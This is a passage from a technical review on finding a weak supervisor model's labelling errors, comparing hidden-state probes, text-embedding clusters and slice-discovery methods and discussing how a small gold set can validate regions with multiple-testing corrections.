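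Ashuach and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model, they trained probes on its own hidden states, on the other two models' states and on those of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text encoder. All the probes read only the question. In an additional experiment, they added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B. These experiments come close to comparing all three candidate spaces for a language-model supervisor, although the larger model, unlike a strong student, hadn't trained on the smaller models' answers.

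On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states did not consistently predict its errors better than another model's. With the larger model included, the AUC from a model's own states, averaged over layers, was between 0.012 lower and 0.021 higher than the best other language model's on three sets of factual questions. Only Gemma clearly gained from using its own states, and its states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' errors. On GSM1K, a set of maths word problems, models' own states did worse by 0.011 to 0.025. The text encoder matched models' own states on maths and was only slightly behind on facts.

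Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths questions. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The table gives the AUC advantage of using a model's own hidden states for the three smaller models, again with Qwen-3-32B among the alternatives.

| Questions where the models differ | Average over layers | Best layer |
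|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.015 to 0.034 | 0.030 to 0.081 |
| HotpotQA | 0.015 to 0.025 | 0.031 to 0.042 |
| Mintaka | 0.016 to 0.032 | 0.033 to 0.065 |

The advantage appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers. Ashuach and colleagues think it reflects whether a particular model retrieves a particular fact. There was no such advantage on maths, which suggests that a problem's structure determines its difficulty for all the models.

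This test probably exaggerates the advantage of using a model's own hidden states. A probe on another model's states will have learned to treat signs of that model's success as signs of the supervisor's success, because the two usually coincide. On the selected questions, one model always succeeds where the other fails, so those signs mislead the probe. A gap still shows that at least one model's states contain private information, but part of the gap comes from this effect. We also can't apply the test to a text encoder in the same way, because an encoder doesn't answer questions.

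The disagreements are still useful in practice. When there are only two possible labels and the supervisor and student disagree, exactly one of them is right. One can therefore find every such input in the pool without gold labels, and it makes sense to include the supervisor's own hidden states when deciding which model to believe.

### Clusters in text embeddings

Researchers who group language models' failures often use a general text encoder instead of hidden states. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ProbeLLM* that embeddings of the prompt alone tend to cluster by topic, which mixes different kinds of mistake. For example, a cluster of history questions might contain confused dates, misread questions and invented names.

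They solve this by having GPT-5.2 compare the model's answer with the correct one and describe the mistake. They then embed the question and the description together and look for dense clusters. They find where a cluster ends by pairing failures at its edge with the nearest questions that the model answered correctly. This method can organise the errors in a gold set but not those in the unlabelled pool, because the descriptions require the correct answers. *GreenTEA* (2025) has the same limitation because it groups wrong answers by a sentence encoder's embeddings of the correct ones. *FLEx* (2026) instead clusters errors by the model's own final-layer state after it has processed the question and the output, which are both available for the whole pool.

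Saban clustered 1,253 tasks by topic, using text embeddings, and by error, using lists of which of 18 models had passed each task. The tasks came from six benchmarks, and at least one leading model had failed each task. With text alone, only 40% of the clusters contained tasks from more than one benchmark, and 45% of the tasks didn't fit in any cluster. With the pass/fail lists alone, the figures were 81% and 20%. Combining the two with a small weight on text left only 3% of the tasks unclustered.

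These figures suggest that text embeddings mostly reproduce the subject matter of the benchmarks. But more than half of the pass/fail entries were missing, and Saban filled them with each model's average. Tasks with the same gaps therefore look alike even if they come from different benchmarks, which inflates the contrast. A cluster that spans benchmarks also isn't necessarily better at predicting one model's errors. Pass/fail lists require a correct answer for every task, so they can't replace an embedding on the pool.

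Even so, a few patterns can account for many of a language model's errors. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) describes simple filters that catch errors in generated text. When Qwen-7B wrote code in MLIR, a language used inside compilers, three filters caught 51.7% of its errors. One of them, which caught 35%, only checked for three nonexistent operators. These patterns are in the output, and an embedding of the prompt could easily miss them. An encoder should therefore embed the supervisor's answer along with the input whenever the answer is more than a class label.

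### The toxic-comment classifier

In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, clusters of text did reveal a classifier's errors. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to detect toxic comments in CivilComments, a collection of 244,436 online comments. They then ran their graph-based search, MCSD, and three other methods on the truly toxic comments and, separately, on the truly non-toxic ones. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in each slice, or group of comments, that a method found, so lower is better.

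| Method | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 25.2% | 60.8% |
| PlaneSpot | 46.3% | 96.5% |
| Spotlight | 48.6% | 91.0% |
| Domino | 56.1% | 87.9% |
| All comments | 61.2% | 90.9% |

Yu and colleagues described the toxic slice by giving ChatGPT ten comments from it and ten other toxic comments, then checking its description themselves. Most comments in the slice expressed positive attitudes towards minority groups but were offensive in some other way. The classifier apparently treated the positive attitude as a sign that a comment wasn't toxic. These errors shared a topic and a stance, which text embeddings represent well, so a space that groups comments by subject could reveal them.

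The embeddings came from the original pretrained BERT, the model that Yu and colleagues had fine-tuned into the classifier. The study doesn't compare them with the classifier's own features or with those of an independent encoder. The results show that a supervisor's original pretrained model can reveal some of the supervisor's errors. They also depend heavily on the search rule, since PlaneSpot's slice of non-toxic comments in the same space had fewer errors than average.

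Without true labels, the toxic slice would stand out less. Suppose 20% of comments are toxic, both overall and among those positive about minorities, and the classifier has its usual 90.9% accuracy on non-toxic comments. Of the comments positive about minorities that it labels non-toxic, about 17% would actually be toxic, compared with 10% for the whole pool. That difference is useful, but 17% is far below the 75% error rate that Yu and colleagues found in the toxic slice.

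### Probes and clusters for a weak supervisor

The supervisor's own hidden states at the position of its label are a sensible default input for a probe, since outside models rarely do much better on factual questions. A stronger model is more attractive for maths, or when it can check the answer using what it learned in training, as Qwen did with Llama's answers. Most of this evidence comes from questions with definite answers, so it may not apply to supervisors that grade essays or compare two chatbot replies.

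The probe results don't show which space to cluster in, because none of these experiments clusters the same language model's errors both in its own hidden states and in another model's. A general text encoder is a reasonable choice if the errors are likely to follow subject matter, as they did for the toxic comments. Errors like those on sarcastic reviews would be spread across topic clusters, and a probe trained on gold labels would have a better chance of finding them.

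## How can a small gold set choose between the spaces?

No candidate space is best on every dataset, so anyone with a new supervisor has to choose one for the pool at hand. Picking the space where the pool forms the neatest clusters requires no gold labels, but it can easily lead to the wrong choice because neatness doesn't measure the supervisor's errors.

### Neat clusters

The usual measure is the silhouette score. For an input $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and $b_i$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

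$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i,\, b_i)}$$

The average over all inputs is close to 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap.

Sohoni and colleagues used the silhouette score in GEORGE to choose the number of clusters and the method for reducing the classifier's features. When they tried BiT embeddings, the clusters had much lower silhouette scores than those from the classifier's own features on every dataset. Choosing by silhouette would therefore have picked the wrong space on CelebA, where blond men made up 93% of the best BiT cluster and only 14% of the best own-feature cluster. It would have picked the right space on the other three datasets, but only because the classifier's own features always scored higher.

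Part of the trouble is that extra dimensions can lower the silhouette score without making the groups harder to separate. On CelebA, GEORGE clustered the model's own features in one dimension and the BiT embeddings in 2,048. Suppose two groups each have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 6 apart. A threshold halfway between the centres sorts 99.9% of the inputs correctly in any number of dimensions. But the silhouette score is about 0.8 in one dimension and about 0.004 in 2,048, where two members of the same group are typically 64 apart and two members of different groups 64.3 apart.

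*Deep Clustering Evaluation* (Wang and Ye, 2024) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the silhouette score tends to zero in this way as dimensions are added. It also proves that comparing scores across spaces can fail even if the score ranks clusterings perfectly within each space. Wang and Ye instead score every clustering in every space, find groups of spaces that rank the clusterings similarly, and average the scores within the best group. This makes the comparison fairer, but it still uses no labels, so CLIP's clusters would get the same score whichever supervisor had labelled the pool, even though two supervisors can make entirely different mistakes.

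### Compact slices

Manifold compactness, the average number of nearest-neighbour links that a slice's members have to one another, avoids the problem with dimensions. Every input has ten neighbours in every space, so the scale stays the same. But it doesn't use the errors either. Yu and colleagues ran their search, MCSD, with three encoders on photographs of people who weren't blond:

| Encoder | Compactness of the slice | Classifier's accuracy in the slice |
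|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 version | 5.54 | 75.7% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 5.38 | 71.7% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels | 4.75 | 67.0% |

The most compact slice had the fewest errors, and the least compact had the most. For blond people, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP came first on both measures, so compactness can be a useful guide, but it isn't reliable enough for picking the encoder.

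Yu and colleagues use both held-out data and compactness to set $\lambda$, the weight that MCSD gives to coherence. They find a slice on half of the labelled data and apply it to the other half. Among the settings where accuracy in the slice is at least 15 points below average, they choose the one with the most compact slice. For blond people they chose $\lambda = 2$, which gave an accuracy of 33.8% in the slice, although $\lambda = 0.8$ would have given 18.1%. This is sensible if people need to interpret the slice. To find wrong labels, one would instead maximize the held-out error rate, perhaps with a minimum level of compactness.

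### Slices that look coherent to people

A user study in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* found that looking at the slices doesn't solve the problem. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 to detect objects in COCO photographs, without planting any errors. They made 60 groups of photographs, 20 each with Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline that picked misclassified photographs at random. Fifteen computer science students each saw the top 20 photographs from each of 12 groups. For each group, they wrote down the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza.

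To check a hypothesis, the researchers ranked photographs of the same object by their similarity in CLIP's space to the description, then picked up to 40 that actually matched it. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 points below its accuracy on the object in general. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

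| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Average number of photographs matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's lead over the baseline was statistically significant. Slices from both Domino and PlaneSpot were easier to describe than random errors, but descriptions that fit their slices well were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of a slice's 20 photographs matched the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on the two methods' slices. Three students looked at each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices.

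This is probably because slice discovery methods search for errors, so the photographs they return can be an unrepresentative sample of the group they seem to show. The check avoided this problem by selecting photographs for their content, regardless of whether the model had failed on them. However, these photographs came from the same test set as the slices, so some may also have been in the slices. Such overlap would tend to make the hypotheses look better than they were.

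A description of where a weak supervisor's labels are wrong, such as "broccoli on pizza", is useful because people can apply it to unlabelled inputs. But like a region of an embedding space, it needs to be tested on fresh data. If the description fails, the region may still be real, since people may have described it badly.

### Testing regions on held-out labels

Sohoni and colleagues suggest using a small labelled set to choose between clusterings, though they didn't try it. For a weak supervisor, the procedure could go as follows.

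1. Split the gold set at random into a search part and a test part.
2. In each space, run the same search rule on the search part, and record the error rate of each region it finds.
3. Assign every input in the test part to a region, using only its embedding and weak label.
4. Use the gold labels in the test part to measure how well each space's regions predict the errors.

Using the gold label in step 3 is an easy mistake, and it would make the supervisor's own space look much better than it is, as in the bird example.

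*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar procedure for groups defined by attributes such as age and sex. It finds groups in one part of the data. For each group, it then draws 1,000 random subsets of another part, with the same size and class balance as the group. If few of these subsets score as badly as the group, the group is probably a real weakness. To test a weak supervisor, one could instead match the subsets on weak label and confidence, so that a region can't pass just because the supervisor is unsure there. *SubROC* keeps a separate part of the data for the final evaluation. This separate part also matters when choosing a space, because the winning space's score on the test part is partly luck.

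There are two natural ways to score a space in step 4. One is log loss. If a space's regions imply that input $i$ has probability $p_i$ of a wrong weak label, and $e_i$ is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 otherwise, the loss on $m$ test inputs is

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[e_i \ln p_i + (1 - e_i)\ln(1 - p_i)\big]$$

This loss rewards accurate error rates as well as a good ranking. The rates should be pulled towards the average before testing. Otherwise, a region where all three search labels were wrong would get $p_i = 1$, and a single correct label there in the test part would make the loss infinite.

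The other score is the number of errors caught per label inspected. If someone can check 100 more inputs, the better space by this score is the one that would help them find more wrong labels. In the sarcastic reviews example, checking 100 inputs from a region that captured those reviews would catch about 55 wrong labels, while checking 100 random inputs would catch about 10.

The comparison should include a baseline that predicts errors using only the weak label and the supervisor's confidence. If a region predicts errors no better than this baseline, embedding the pool isn't worthwhile.

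Small test sets make these scores noisy. Suppose a space isolates the sarcastic reviews perfectly and gives the right error rates, 55% inside the region and 5% outside. Its log loss is 0.247, versus 0.325 for predicting 10% everywhere. With 100 test labels, the standard error of this difference is about 0.045, so even a perfect region would beat the baseline by only 1.7 standard errors on average. Cross-validation uses the labels more efficiently by repeating the split so that each gold label is used for testing once. But it finds different regions each time, so it evaluates a space and a search rule together, not any particular region.

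The best space can also depend on the size of the gold set. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) describes one representation made of noisy labels, which a predictor can learn from quickly, and another that allows a lower loss once there is enough data. A supervisor's own embeddings could resemble the first, and a student's could resemble the second. Repeating the comparison with a quarter, half and all of the search labels would show whether the ranking changes as labels are added.

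If the gold set is small, the space should also have few regions. In their theory of weak supervision, Chen and colleagues show that dividing a space into more regions reduces the bias from treating unlike inputs as alike but increases the variance in proportion to the number of regions. Across their six tasks, which had between 187 and 64,130 unlabelled inputs, the best number of regions was between one and six.

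### How many labels a region needs

Suppose the supervisor's error rate is 20%, and a candidate region contains 30 test labels. By chance alone, about six would be wrong. If 12 are wrong, the region looks twice as bad as average, and the probability of at least 12 errors by chance is

$$\sum_{k=12}^{30}\binom{30}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{30-k} \approx 0.0095$$

That would be convincing for a single region chosen in advance. But a search that returns ten regions in each of three spaces gives 30 chances to be misled. If none of the regions were real and the tests were independent, at least one would reach 12 errors about a quarter of the time. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests.

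| Errors among 30 labels | Probability by chance | Passes with 30 regions (threshold 0.0017) | Passes with 3 regions (threshold 0.017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.0256 | no | no |
| 12 | 0.0095 | no | yes |
| 13 | 0.0031 | no | yes |
| 14 | 0.0009 | yes | yes |

With 30 regions, the test misses many real ones. A region with a true error rate of 40% would reach the required 14 errors only 29% of the time, compared with 71% at a true rate of 50% and 95% at 60%. Testing fewer regions therefore helps. For instance, testing only the region in each space that looked worst on the search part would lower the requirement to 12 errors (last column).

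Other corrections are less strict. Siegl and colleagues use the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of findings that are false and remains valid when the tests are related, as they are when regions from different spaces overlap. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) favours α-investing, which tests slices in order and takes advantage of the earlier ones being more likely to be real. *FreaAI* (2021) uses an uncorrected test only to discard weak candidates. In one of its examples, a slice of 21 loan records had a p-value of 0.193, high enough to justify ignoring the slice.

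Showing that one space is better than another takes more labels than showing that each has a useful region. Suppose the best region in the student's space and the best in CLIP's each contain 30 test labels, with 14 errors in the student's region and ten in CLIP's. If eight of the errors are in both regions, the comparison depends on the other eight, six in the student's region and two in CLIP's. Eight fair coin flips would split at least this unevenly 29% of the time, so these labels are too few to show which space is better.

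### Slices with 2% of the data

Getting 30 test labels in a slice that makes up 2% of the data takes a random test set of 1,500. Half of a gold set of 200 would contain about two members of the slice. Even if both had wrong weak labels, the probability of that happening by chance would be 0.04, far above the threshold for 30 regions. The slice would need at least four members in that half, all with wrong weak labels, to pass.

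Choosing which inputs to label greatly reduces the number of gold labels needed. Clustering doesn't require gold labels, so one can cluster the pool first and then label the same number of inputs in each cluster. Suppose a pool of 10,000 inputs falls into 50 clusters of 200 in some embedding space, and 80% of the weak labels are wrong in one cluster, compared with 20% elsewhere. With four gold labels per cluster, 200 in all, there would be an 82% chance of finding at least three errors among the bad cluster's four labeled inputs. On average, between one and two of the other 49 clusters would also show at least three.

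One can then buy ten new gold labels from each suspect cluster. With three suspects, a cluster is confirmed as bad if the weak supervisor got at least six of the ten wrong. The bad cluster would meet this threshold 97% of the time, and an ordinary one less than 1% of the time. The search takes about 230 gold labels instead of thousands. Comparing three spaces would produce more suspects to check, but it wouldn't triple the number of labels needed in the first round, because each labelled input belongs to a cluster in every space.

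This works only if the slice forms its own cluster, which the choice of space is meant to ensure. The benefit is also modest, because the bad cluster would contain about 160 wrong labels, or 8% of the errors in the pool.

### Combining the spaces

If the gold set can't separate the candidates, one might use all of them. The simplest way is to join the embeddings end to end, but then the one with the largest numbers dominates the distances. Dividing each embedding by its typical distance $\sigma$ between two random inputs gives all three equal influence:

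$$d^2(x, x') = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \frac{\lVert \phi_k(x) - \phi_k(x') \rVert^2}{\sigma_k^2}$$

Even so, joining the spaces dilutes the distinctions each one captures best. If sarcasm accounts for 30% of the average squared distance in one space and none in the other two, it accounts for only 10% in the joint space.

In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) tested joint embeddings in Domino. They trained small chest X-ray classifiers with planted slices, then searched for those slices in test sets of 300 images, about the size of a small gold set. The embeddings represented the image, the radiologist's report, and metadata such as the angle of the X-ray. The scores are precision-at-10, averaged over 100 runs.

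| Embedding | Correlation | Rare | Noisy-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Report | 0.578 | 0.736 | 0.687 |
| Metadata | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Image and report | 0.565 | 0.696 | 0.649 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| All three | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |

Joining all three sources was never best, and on noisy-label slices it was worse than using the image alone. The rare slice fits the dilution argument well. It consisted of X-rays taken from the side, which the metadata records directly, and adding anything to the metadata lowered the score. But joining two sources worked best on the other two kinds of slice. All the embeddings came from one encoder, BioMedCLIP, so the experiment combined different kinds of information rather than the spaces of different models.

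Sohoni and colleagues also found that joining a UMAP projection to the component at right angles to the decision boundary made GEORGE worse. Joining also requires choices about scale. For PlaneSpot, Plumb and colleagues rescale the map's two coordinates to run from 0 to 1, then choose a weight for the classifier's confidence. Three models with thousands of dimensions require much more tuning, and every setting tried on the gold set is another chance to be misled.

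A second approach is to search each space separately and flag any input that falls in a confirmed region of any space. This preserves each space's geometry, but an added region should be tested on inputs that the earlier ones haven't flagged. Suppose a region in the student's space has 500 inputs and 250 errors, and one in CLIP's space has 500 inputs and 200 errors. If they share 300 inputs with 160 errors, CLIP's region adds 200 inputs with 40 errors. The error rate is 40% across CLIP's whole region but 20% among the inputs it adds, which is no higher than the supervisor's average.

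The third approach is to train an error predictor on all the spaces. Since a predictor that reads thousands of coordinates could fit 200 gold labels perfectly without learning anything, it is safer to reduce each space to one number per input, such as the error rate among its nearest gold neighbours with the same weak label, leaving out the input's own label. A logistic regression can then combine the three numbers with the weak label and the supervisor's confidence:

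$$\ln\frac{P(\text{error})}{1 - P(\text{error})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \hat{y} + \beta_2\,\text{confidence} + \beta_3 r_{\text{own}} + \beta_4 r_{\text{student}} + \beta_5 r_{\text{encoder}}$$

Removing one of the three rates and measuring the held-out loss again shows whether that space adds anything to the others.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some support for passing on a summary instead of raw coordinates, although they predicted true labels rather than errors. The task was to decide whether two people in a news story are married. A linear classifier trained on GPT-3 embeddings with a small labelled set had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 15.7. A version that also trained on their method's estimated labels, and took the method's prediction as an extra input, reached 49.6. The method's prediction alone scored 52.2, so adding the raw embedding to that summary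 did not improve the result.
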